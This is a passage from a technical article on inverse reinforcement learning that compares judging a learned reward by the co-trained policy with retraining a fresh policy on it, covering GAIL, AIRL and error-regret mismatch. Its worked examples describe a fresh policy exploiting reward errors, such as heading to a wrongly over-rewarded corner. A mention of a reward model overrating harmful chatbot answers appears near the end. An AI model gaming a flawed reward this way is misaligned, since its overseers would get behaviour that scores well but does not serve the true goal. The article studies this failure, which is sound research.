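# Judging a learned reward by retraining a policy from scratch or by the policy trained alongside it

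## The two tests and how they came apart

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from recordings of an expert, for example driving a car or moving a robot. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action so that the expert's behaviour earns a high total. Most current methods train a policy, the rule that chooses actions, while they are still learning the reward. Researchers can then judge the result in two ways. They can measure how well that policy behaves, or they can freeze the reward, set the policy aside and test whether a new policy learns the expert's behaviour from the reward alone. The two tests gave much the same results for the earliest IRL methods, but they can give very different results for the methods in common use since 2016.

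### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy through the environment is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

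r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for the policy with the highest expected return, by letting an agent act, collect rewards and adjust.

IRL infers the reward r from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also ran into its central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it is always a valid but useless solution.

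Some of this ambiguity has a precise form called potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the policy does. They therefore don't change the ranking of policies, but they do change how hard it is to find the best one. In a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, an untrained policy wanders for a long time before receiving any. If Φ is minus the distance to the exit, every step in the right direction earns a reward immediately. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the undiscounted version, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the ideal case it describes, Φ(s) is the return that an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, and actions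 have certain outcomes, so an agent needs to look only one step ahead to act optimally. A learned reward can therefore rank policies correctly and still be very slow to train on.

### The double loop

When the expert's policy is fully known and the states are few, Ng and Russell needed no RL at all. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and write R for the list of state rewards. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

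(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every entry. The product (I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R is the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition says that the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any alternative does. Linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy it. To avoid the all-zero answer, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best, and that stayed small and mostly zero.

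In practice, we have only recorded trajectories from the expert, not the full policy, so the method is iterative. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introductory article in The Gradient, describes the steps. The method starts a list of candidate policies with a random one. It picks the reward weights that most favour the expert over every policy on the list, runs a standard RL algorithm to find the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats.

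*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this scheme into an algorithm with a stopping rule. It assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s). For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another or is keeping to the middle lane. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. On each pass, the algorithm finds the weights that maximize t, the margin by which the expert's expected return exceeds that of every policy found so far. If t is below a tolerance ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for the new weights, measures its μ and repeats.

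Each pass of the outer loop therefore solves a full RL problem, training a policy on a fixed reward to check the current guess. The algorithm returns every policy it found, and Abbeel and Ng promise only that at least one of them, or a random mixture of several, will perform nearly as well as the expert. They also say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, keeps the double loop and changes the criterion. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular formulation of the problem when Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed it. It looks for the reward r that maximises

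E_expert[r] − max over π of ( E_π[r] + H(π) ).

E_expert[r] and E_π[r] are the expected returns of the expert and of a policy π under r, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how randomly it acts. The inner maximisation is again an RL problem, with a bonus for randomness. The bonus also deals with the all-zero reward, because the best policy for it now acts uniformly at random, unlike an expert. Ziebart's 2008 algorithm solved the inner problem each time the reward changed, using a variant of value iteration, a standard exact method for small environments.

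### What GAIL changed

Solving an RL problem even once takes a lot of computation when the environment is a simulated humanoid and the policy is a neural network, so solving it again after every adjustment of the reward is often impractical. Ho and Ermon (2016) gave this as their reason for dropping the inner RL loop in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which introduced GAIL. They also asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should learn a reward at all.

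Ho and Ermon's argument uses the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. They proved that running IRL and then RL on the resulting reward gives the same policy as directly searching for one with high entropy and an occupancy measure close to the expert's. Different ways of penalising complicated rewards in the IRL step correspond to different measures of closeness. Someone who only needs the policy can therefore solve the direct problem without finishing the reward computation.

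GAIL solves it with a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a state and action and estimates whether they came from the policy or from the expert. Ho and Ermon wrote D(s, a) for the estimated probability that the pair came from the policy. Training searches for a balance point of

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ H(π),

which the discriminator's updates push up and the policy's updates push down. The entropy weight λ sets how much the policy gains by acting randomly; Ho and Ermon left it at zero on all their tasks but one. Each round has three parts. The current policy generates some trajectories. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling them from the expert's. The policy then takes one step to lower its cost, log D(s, a), with a limit on how far it may move from its previous version. Then the next round begins, with a slightly different discriminator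 and the same policy, slightly improved.

In GAIL, no policy trains to completion on any one discriminator. Ho and Ermon described the discriminator as a "local cost function", which guides the policy's next update. A double loop requires an RL run at every reward update. GAIL needs fewer environment steps than that, but by Ho and Ermon's account it still took about as many as training the expert from the true reward, which is roughly one RL run.

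Adversarial imitation became the dominant approach. AIRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the alternating steps but builds the discriminator around a separate function f intended to serve as a reward. As Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, set it out, the AIRL discriminator is

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) ),

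where D now stands for the probability that the step came from the expert, and the policy's training signal works out as f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). Methods that learn from preferences have a similar structure. There a person or a program compares pairs of short behaviour clips, a reward model learns to predict the choices, and a policy trains on that model and supplies the next clips.

Before this change, researchers judged many IRL algorithms by the optimal actions for their learned costs, as Ho and Ermon noted, so the policy they scored was one that the learned reward could produce by itself. After the change, the final policy had been trained on a long sequence of rewards, of which only the last was kept. Sapora and colleagues conclude that with only a little policy optimisation per reward update, nothing ensures that the final reward can train a policy from scratch.

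### Why keep the reward

This may not matter to someone who needs a policy for one robot in one unchanging environment, since the policy works and they can discard the reward. The argument for wanting the reward as well predates the deep learning methods. Abbeel and Ng described RL as founded on the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

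Sapora and colleagues compare policies and rewards using the example of drivers in a road network. A policy for reaching one destination must store a number for each road leaving each junction, and a new destination needs a new policy. With 1,000 junctions and four roads leaving each, a policy takes 4,000 numbers for one destination and 4 million for all of them. A reward that records how much drivers like or dislike each road takes 4,000 numbers in total, and a planner can use it to compute the route to any destination. They add that Google Maps builds on IRL largely for this reason.

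The same reasoning applies when the body or the physics changes. A policy for a walking robot encodes joint movements that suit its own legs, and longer legs call for different ones, but the aim of moving forward without falling stays the same. The dynamics also change when engineers learn a reward in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and then optimise it on real hardware. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, mention that a learned reward can also be used in an unchanged environment, to train a new policy with a more powerful RL algorithm or a different network architecture from the one available when the reward was learned. Glazer and colleagues want a reward for general good conduct, such as handling delicate objects with care, that they can add to the separate reward for each household chore.

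Finally, people may want to inspect the learned reward itself. Ng and Russell proposed IRL partly as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising. A policy that copies the system's behaviour doesn't show this, so the reward is the only useful output for that purpose.

### The two protocols

In-loop evaluation scores the co-trained policy, the one that trained while the reward was still changing. In a controlled experiment the researcher knows the ground-truth reward, the one the expert was really following, and uses it for scoring while hiding it from the learner. The procedure that Ho and Ermon followed is typical:

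1. Train an expert on the ground-truth reward with ordinary RL and record some of its trajectories.
2. Initialise a policy and a discriminator at random, and update them in turn until the interaction budget runs out.
3. Keep the policy as it stands. Reinitialise nothing and train nothing further. The discriminator plays no part from here on.
4. Run the policy in the same environment and add up the ground-truth reward it collects.
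5. Compare that total with the expert's. Ho and Ermon put results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

The retraining test scores a fresh policy, one that has only ever seen the final reward. McKinney and colleagues call it the "relearner" and the co-trained policy the "sampler". Their protocol, carried over to demonstrations, goes like this:

1. Learn the reward in the usual way, to the end of the run.
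2. Freeze the reward at its final parameters. It receives no more updates, whatever the new policy does.
3. Set the co-trained policy aside and initialise a new one at random.
4. Train the new policy by RL on the frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues use the same algorithm that trained the co-trained policy, so that a difference in results does not come from a difference in algorithms. In environments small enough to write out as a table, they compute the best policy for the frozen reward directly, with a small entropy bonus.
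5. Score the new policy on the ground-truth reward, and compare it with the co-trained policy and with the expert.

The retraining test adds a comparison between the fresh policy and the co-trained one. If the co-trained policy falls short of the expert, imitation has partly failed. If it matches the expert but the fresh policy does not, the shortfall comes from the frozen reward, the new training run, or both. Training outcomes also vary with the random starting point, so one fresh policy per reward is weak evidence. McKinney and colleagues trained five for each reward in their continuous-control experiments.

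Step 2 differs between methods in ways that matter. In AIRL, the experimenter has to choose between freezing f alone and freezing the full training signal. The second term of that signal, −log π(a | s), depends on a policy that no longer exists. Glazer and colleagues train the fresh policy on f plus a task reward that they assume is known, then check only the behavior that f was supposed to teach, such as moving a robot arm at a set speed.

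Training each fresh policy takes one full RL run. The experimenter does this only after the reward has been learned, so it takes little compute compared with the old double loop, which trained a policy at every reward update. Even so, McKinney and colleagues found that earlier work on preference-based rewards had mostly reported results only for the co-trained policy.

### The same environment or a changed one

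Step 4 doesn't specify where the fresh policy trains. If it trains in the source environment, where the reward was learned, only the policy's initialization and the randomness in training change, so this is the easiest version of the test for a reward to pass.

Retraining in a target environment also changes the world the policy acts in. Sapora and colleagues ran both versions on simulated walking and hopping robots. In one kind of target, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. For the other, they sampled ten variants of each robot with different limb lengths and joint ranges. The learner had no access to either kind of target while inferring the reward.

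Testing a reward in a changed environment requires different baselines. If 5 per cent of actions in the target environment are random, it may be impossible for any policy to match the expert's original score, so a policy trained there on the ground-truth reward is a fairer upper baseline. As a lower baseline, Sapora and colleagues used behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state and involves no reward. Most people want a learned reward for transfer, so the target test is the more relevant of the two, but its failures are harder to diagnose. The reward may depend on something about the source environment's physics that no longer holds, or it may never have been able to train a policy in any environment. Only a run in the source environment can distinguish between these explanations.

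## What adversarial training guarantees about the final reward

The theory behind adversarial imitation treats training as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses a reward. Its main guarantees concern the policy and constrain the reward only loosely. A run can satisfy all of them and still end with a reward from which a policy trained from scratch learns nothing.

### A game whose value is zero

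Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, showed that one kind of game underlies a large family of imitation methods. In the notation of Sapora and colleagues, the version that matters here is

min over π, max over f of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, f) is the expected return of policy π under reward f. (Swamy and colleagues treat f as a cost, which reverses the signs.) The reward player looks for the reward under which the expert beats the current policy by the widest margin, and the policy player tries to keep this margin small. The rewards come from a bounded, convex class that contains −f whenever it contains f, so it also contains the all-zero reward, which is halfway between them.

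If the policy player commits first, copying the expert makes the difference zero for every f. No policy can do better, because the reward player can always choose f = 0. The min-max value is therefore zero.

Now suppose the reward player commits first. The best answer to a fixed f is the optimal policy for f, which leaves

J(π_E, f) − max over π of J(π, f).

This is the negative of the expert's shortfall from the optimum under f. It is never positive, and it equals zero exactly when the expert is optimal for f. The max-min value is therefore zero, and every reward under which the expert is optimal attains it. Ng and Russell were looking for these same rewards in 2000, and they still include the all-zero reward.

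In a zero-sum game, any best policy paired with any best reward forms an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. The expert's policy paired with the all-zero reward is therefore an equilibrium. In-loop evaluation would give this outcome a perfect score, but a new policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward would receive zero whatever it did.

A reward for staying on the road is maximised by a careful commuter, but also by every other driver who stays on the road, so a policy trained from scratch may learn to drive like any of them. Potential-based shaping can make a reward easier to train on, but it adds the same amount to the expert's and the learner's returns, so it cancels out of the game. Sapora and colleagues point out that the game therefore doesn't favour rewards that are easy to train on.

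In practice, training stops only near an equilibrium, which weakens the constraint on the reward further. If a reward under which the expert does badly is multiplied by 0.001, the expert's shortfall shrinks a thousandfold, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Any fixed tolerance therefore allows rewards that rank a bad policy above the expert if their values are small enough.

The guarantee for the policy is much stronger. If no reward in the class separates the policy from the expert by more than ε per step, neither does the ground-truth reward, as long as it belongs to the class. Over T steps, the policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to εT. Swamy and colleagues' main theorem accordingly guarantees an approximate equilibrium strategy "for the policy player".

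### The discriminator at its optimum

GAIL plays a related game, in which a classification loss replaces the difference in returns. Let D(s, a) be the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert (GAIL's own D is one minus this). Write ρ_E and ρ_π for the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. The discriminator maximises the sum, over all pairs, of

ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)).

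A sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose its output for each pair separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and hence

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / ( ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) ).

The odds D*/(1 − D*) equal ρ_E/ρ_π, so the log-odds are

ℓ(s, a) = log ρ_E(s, a) − log ρ_π(s, a).

ℓ is positive where the expert goes more often than the policy and negative where the expert goes less often. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the formulas that GAIL, AIRL and two later variants use to turn ℓ into a reward. The last column below follows from those formulas.

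| Method | Reward | Reward when ℓ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + exp ℓ) | 0.69 |
| AIRL | ℓ | 0 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ exp ℓ | 0 |
| GAIL-heuristic | −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)) | −0.69 |

All four rewards depend only on ℓ. Once the policy matches the expert, ℓ is zero and D is one half at every pair they visit, so each reward is constant across those pairs. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced AIRL, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) gave this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. If episodes can end early, the constant can also mislead a new policy trained on it. At 0.69 per step, the policy earns more by prolonging the episode, and at −0.69 it earns more by ending it, whatever the expert did.

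This collapse results from successful training. Ho and Ermon showed that the optimal discriminator's score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, which is zero only when the two coincide. Training the policy reduces this divergence, so the better the policy imitates the expert, the less the reward distinguishes between them. For state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, the ratio of their occupancy measures is undefined, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

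Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, call such a reward non-stationary. It changes in every round and is useless for training a new policy after convergence. They contrast it with a stationary reward, a fixed function that yields the expert's behaviour when a policy trains on it from scratch to convergence.

f-IRL still trains a discriminator, but only to estimate the ratio of expert to policy visits. It then uses that ratio to compute a gradient, which updates a separate reward function. When the ratio reaches one everywhere, the gradient is zero and the reward function keeps what it has learned, whereas in GAIL the reward itself becomes flat.

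### What AIRL's discriminator keeps

AIRL gets a lasting reward out of the discriminator by building the current policy into its formula. The odds that a step came from the expert are then exp f(s, a) / π(a | s), and at the optimum they must still equal ρ_E/ρ_π. Each occupancy measure is the frequency of the state, d(s), times the probability of the action in that state. The factor π(a | s) therefore cancels, leaving

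f*(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ).

The second term is zero when the policy visits each state as often as the expert does, which leaves the log of the expert's policy, the optimum that Fu and colleagues derive. If there is only one state, the second term is always zero, so f* equals the log of the expert's policy however bad the current policy is. The algorithm already has access to π, so f doesn't have to change with it.

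The policy's full training signal, f − log π, still goes to zero when imitation succeeds. The result of the retraining test therefore depends on what the experimenter freezes. Freezing the full signal, including the co-trained policy, gives the fresh policy a constant, while freezing only f gives it the expert's log-probabilities.

A third option is to keep the −log π term but compute it from the fresh policy's own probabilities. The average of −log π over the actions the policy takes is the policy's entropy, so maximising f − log π this way is the same as RL on f with an entropy weight of 1, as Fu and colleagues show.

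The optimal f scores an action by how often the expert takes it in that state, and does not separately represent what the expert wanted. Fu and colleagues call f "heavily *entangled*" with the training environment, so their full method splits it into a reward and a shaping term.

### An illustration with one state

The following example is a calculation, not an experiment. There is one state with two actions, and the expert picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The discriminator is always optimal. The policy's reward is the log-ratio log π_E(a) − log π(a), and the policy also earns an entropy bonus with weight w.

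For a fixed reward r, the best policy under this bonus is proportional to exp(r/w). Training comes to rest when that policy is the same as the one already inside r:

π(a) ∝ ( π_E(a) / π(a) )^(1/w).

Collecting the powers of π gives

π(a) ∝ π_E(a)^(1/(1+w)),

and substituting this back into the log-ratio gives the reward left at the end of training:

r(a) = ( w/(1+w) ) log π_E(a) + constant.

With an entropy weight of w = 0, the policy equals the expert and the reward is the same for both actions. With w = 0.01, the co-trained policy picks A with probability 0.798, which any in-loop evaluation would count as a success. The reward for A then exceeds the reward for B by (0.01/1.01) × log 4, or about 0.014, and the discriminator's outputs are 0.5007 for A and 0.4973 for B. An error of 0.02 in the reward gap is enough to reverse the ranking, and an error of only half a percentage point in the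 difference between the two outputs would produce it. Ho and Ermon found a small improvement on a robot-arm task with w = 0.001, which would leave a reward gap of 0.0014 in this example.

Errors of this size do little harm while training continues. If one round's reward favours B by mistake, the policy shifts a little towards B, the log-ratio moves back in favour of A, and the next round corrects the mistake. Once the reward is frozen, any remaining mistake stays in it, and the fresh policy trains on that reward to convergence.

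The AIRL reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for A and log 0.2 = −1.61 for B. The gap of 1.39 is about a hundred times the gap left by the log-ratio. The table gives the probability that a fresh policy picks A when trained to the optimum on each frozen reward.

| Frozen reward | Gap, A minus B | No entropy bonus | Weight 0.01 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, left over at w = 0.01 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.503 |
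| The same, with an error of 0.02 | −0.006 | 0 | 0.348 | 0.498 |
| AIRL's f | 1.386 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| The same, with an error of 0.02 | 1.366 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.797 |

The leftover log-ratio reproduces the co-trained policy only if the fresh policy trains with the same small entropy weight and the reward contains no error. At weight 1, the entropy bonus dominates the reward, and the fresh policy picks each option almost equally often. With the error of 0.02, it picks B about two-thirds of the time at weight 0.01, and always when there is no bonus. The same error makes little difference to AIRL's reward.

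The policy that a fresh learner gets from AIRL's reward also depends on the entropy weight. At weight 1, the policy is proportional to exp f, which exactly matches the expert's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With no entropy bonus, it always picks A. This beats the expert if the ground-truth reward simply favours A and the expert's choices of B were noise, but it fails if the task was to reproduce the expert's mixture. Over many steps, a policy trained without the bonus also steers towards situations where the expert is predictable, because it maximises the sum of the expert's log-probabilities, which are close to zero there and strongly negative where the expert varies.

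### Primal and dual loops

The example assumed that training converges exactly. In practice, both players keep changing their choices, and the standard results about such games concern the whole sequence of choices. These results rely on no-regret strategies, whose average loss comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight. Taking small gradient steps on a convex problem is a typical example.

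Swamy and colleagues distinguish two ways to use such a strategy. In a primal algorithm, the policy player follows the no-regret strategy, and the reward player responds to each policy with the reward that best separates it from the expert. In a dual algorithm, the reward player follows the no-regret strategy, and a complete RL run with an entropy bonus finds the best policy for each reward. They class GAIL as primal, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL as dual. Sapora and colleagues describe primal methods somewhat differently, as small steps by both players, which is closer to how GAIL and AIRL work.

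For a primal loop, the theory covers the average reward. Let π₁, …, π_N be the policies and f₁, …, f_N the rewards chosen against them. Each f_t gives the expert at least as high a return as π_t, because the reward player could otherwise have chosen zero. If the policies have an average regret of at most ε, then no fixed policy can beat the expert by more than ε on average over the N rewards, which means the expert is within ε of optimal under their mean. The argument does not bound how far the expert is from optimal under f_N alone.

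The one-state example shows how far apart the mean and the last reward can be. Let rewards range from −1 to 1, with no entropy bonus. If the current policy picks A with probability 0.81, slightly above the expert's 0.8, the reward that best separates it from the expert is −1 for A and 1 for B. If the next policy picks A with probability 0.79, the best reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. The mean of the two policies is exactly the expert's policy. The mean of the two rewards is zero for both actions, which satisfies the theorem but is useless. A fresh policy trained on the last reward learns to pick one action every time. If the run stops after a policy that picked A slightly too often, that action is B, which the expert picks only one time in five, even though the co-trained policy was within 0.01 of the expert.

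Dual loops guarantee a result for the best iterate, which need not be the last. Each reward f_t is paired with its own optimal policy, so the expert's shortfall under f_t is at least zero. The no-regret property bounds the average shortfall by ε, so at least one round has a shortfall of at most ε. Abbeel and Ng similarly guarantee that at least one of the policies found nearly matches the expert.

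A dual loop does, however, let a designer find the good round. A policy trains to completion on each reward before the reward changes, so its behaviour shows what that reward produces. This evidence is weaker if each inner run starts from the previous policy instead of a random one, since the policy carries over what it learned from earlier rewards. The designer can keep every pair of reward and policy and choose the best. For this reason Sapora and colleagues consider dual methods preferable when the aim is effective retraining, and they cite successful uses in robotics, computer vision and human-computer interaction. In a primal loop, no policy ever trains to completion on any one reward, so even if a good reward appears along the way, the designer can't tell from the run which one it was. Finding out would mean running the retraining test on many saved rewards, at one RL run each, which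 is the computation that GAIL was designed to avoid.

Without an entropy bonus, the policy in a dual loop becomes the problem instead. In the one-state example, the best policy always chooses whichever of A and B has the higher reward, so it never matches the expert's mixture. Swamy and colleagues note that such policies shift rapidly as the reward changes, and that only their average approaches an equilibrium. They add the bonus so that the algorithm can return a single policy.

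*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) attributes unstable training to the min-max structure of the adversarial game. It proposes a non-adversarial method that searches for a trusted reward update at each step.

### What entropy regularisation restores

A positive entropy weight β gives every reward exactly one best policy, often called its soft-optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

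π_f(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β ).

V(s) is the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that a policy can obtain from state s, and Q(s, a) is the corresponding total after taking action a in s. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the entropy bonus rules out the all-zero reward. It also removes the ties between drivers who all stay on the road.

Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then RL on the learned reward produces a policy that matches the expert. In their proof, the reward from a completed maximum-entropy IRL problem and the policy that RL then recovers form a saddle point. Because entropy is strictly concave, only one policy is optimal for that reward, and the proof depends on this uniqueness. If the reward is unrestricted and unpenalized, and the expert's occupancy measure is known exactly, a new policy trained to the optimum reproduces that measure. In theory, then,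 the reward from a finished IRL run passes the retraining test. But the proof relies on an entropy term that Ho and Ermon left out of their experiments on all but one task.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to rewards that are only nearly optimal. The loss of a reward f in the regularised game is

L(f) = max over π of ( J(π, f) + β H(π) ) − J(π_E, f).

If some reward in the class reproduces the expert exactly, their result reduces to

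L(f) − min L = β × KL(expert, π_f),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution of trajectories to that of the soft-optimal policy. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The soft-optimal policy is what a fresh policy becomes if it trains on f to completion with entropy weight β. A bound on the game's loss is therefore also a bound on the result of the retraining test.

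This supplies the missing step in the argument about dual loops. Some round must have a loss within ε of the minimum, so a policy trained from scratch on that round's reward is within ε/β of the expert in KL divergence. Because the loss L is convex in the reward, the same bound holds for the mean of all the rewards, provided the designer averages the reward functions' outputs and not their network weights. The last round's reward still has no guaranteed bound.

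The guarantee still holds when the entropy weight β is small, but it becomes hard to use. In the one-state example, a fresh policy trained on the log-ratio with the error of 0.02 picked A with probability 0.348 at β = 0.01. The KL divergence from the expert to that policy is 0.43, but the reward's loss is only 0.0043 above the minimum, so an optimiser would need to resolve very small differences in the loss to detect the error. At β = 1, a reward that produced the same policy would have an excess loss of 0.43.

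The guarantee also requires solving the inner maximisation over policies exactly, which alternating small steps don't do, and training the fresh policy with the same β. For rewards that are linear in known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the excess KL divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Their bound applies to the exact minimiser of the game's loss on those trajectories, so it doesn't cover the discriminator left when an adversarial run stops.

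Entropy regularisation doesn't make the reward unique, since many rewards share one soft-optimal policy. For the expert's policy π_E, one such reward is β log π_E, which is AIRL's optimal f when β = 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that solving the regularised game over rewards of the form β log p, where p is a candidate policy, is equivalent to fitting p to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is ordinary behavioural cloning. A reward can therefore have the full retraining guarantee in the source environment while encoding only the expert's policy.

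## How errors outside the training data mislead a fresh policy

A learned reward assigns a number to every state, but the training data constrain it only in states that the expert or the co-trained policy visited. Late in training, the co-trained policy rarely leaves the well-visited states, so errors elsewhere do little harm. A fresh policy starts by acting at random, which takes it to other states, and RL then steers it towards the highest rewards, including any that are too high by mistake.

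### An illustration: the room and the corner

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the true reward is 1 per step everywhere in a room except one corner, where it is 0. The learned reward is correct except in that corner, where it gives 10 per step. Only 0.001 of the training data comes from the corner, so the mean error over the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Fresh data from the same source would give about the same mean error.

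The co-trained policy stays in the room and scores 100 on both rewards, so it passes in-loop evaluation. Suppose the corner is one of 25 equal squares. A fresh policy moving at random spends about 4 of its 100 steps there, forty times the rate in the data. Those 4 steps earn 40 of the roughly 136 points it collects on the learned reward. RL strengthens the actions that led to the corner, and the policy eventually goes straight there and stays. It then scores about 1,000 on the learned reward and about 0 on the true one.

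Better optimisation makes this failure more likely. A weak RL algorithm that never tried the corner would stay in the room and pass the retraining test. One reason to keep a reward is to train a new policy with a more powerful algorithm, but doing so also exposes more of the reward's mistakes.

The harm depends on the coverage ratio, which is how often a policy makes a choice divided by how often that choice appears in the data. For single-step problems, such as choosing a response to a prompt, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the learned reward can overstate a policy's value by at most the mean error times the largest such ratio. For the policy that stays in the room, the ratio is about 1, so the overstatement is at most about 0.01 per step. For the policy in the corner, the ratio is 1,000, so the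 overstatement can reach 10 per step, and it does in this example.

### Error-regret mismatch

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch: the learned reward has a low error on the data distribution, yet the policy that optimises it has a large regret. Lukas Fluri's post of the same title gives the definitions. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one and D the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. The error is the average over D of

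|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range R,

where range R is the highest true reward minus the lowest. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy under the true reward, its regret is

( max J − J(π) ) / ( max J − min J ),

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

Given a tolerated error ε and a regret limit L, the distribution D is safe if, for every learned reward with an error of at most ε, every policy optimal for that reward has a regret below L. A single reward that violates this condition makes D unsafe, however unlikely a real training run is to produce it. The definition treats reward learning and policy optimisation as black boxes and assumes that policy optimisation finds an exact optimum. A fresh policy trained to completion on a frozen reward fits that assumption, and the retraining test measures its regret.

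The first main theorem is encouraging. If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any regret limit L above zero there is an error ε small enough to make D safe. As ε shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, until any policy that is optimal for it is good enough. Fluri and his co-authors also prove that it is sufficient to have

ε < ( (1 − γ) / √2 ) × ( range J / range R ) × min D × L,

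where range J is max J − min J and min D is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. They show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

It applies to the corner if discounting replaces the 100-step limit and the corner counts as a single entry in D. A policy can reach either the room or the corner quickly, so (1 − γ) × range J / range R is close to 1. Keeping regret below one half then requires an error below 0.001 × 0.5 / √2, or about 0.00035. The actual error, 0.01, is about 28 times that limit. In an environment with millions of state-action pairs, some pairs must have a probability below one in a million, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion to that probability.

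The second theorem starts from a fixed error ε, which can take any value. The data distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a combined weight below ε in D. Suppose the learned reward equals the highest true reward on every pair this policy visits and is correct everywhere else. No pair's reward changes by more than the full range, so the mean error stays below ε. But the bad policy now collects the maximum reward at every step, so no policy can beat it under the learned reward.

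This condition covers the bad policy's whole route, including the steps on the way to the corner. If the route crosses squares that are common in the data, the theorem doesn't apply, but the fresh policy in the example still fails. So the condition is sufficient for a mismatch but not necessary.

No dataset is safe in an environment with at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair. If ε = 0.01 and there are 100 such policies, their weights in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one has a weight of no more than 0.01. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many languages and styles, some of which will be almost absent from the training data, and a reward model can overrate one of these with hardly any effect on its average error.

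For policy optimisation without regularisation, Fluri and his co-authors also derive a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Computing these inequalities requires the true reward and the environment's transition probabilities, so they are of little use outside toy problems.

The mean error can also overstate the danger. If a learned reward is wrong by the same amount for every action in a given situation, the best action there stays the same. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies single-step problems with errors of this kind and bounds regret using the error that remains after subtracting each situation's average, together with a condition on coverage. In the corner example, the error falls on one of two places that the policy chooses between, so it changes the choice.

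### What coverage can mean in inverse reinforcement learning

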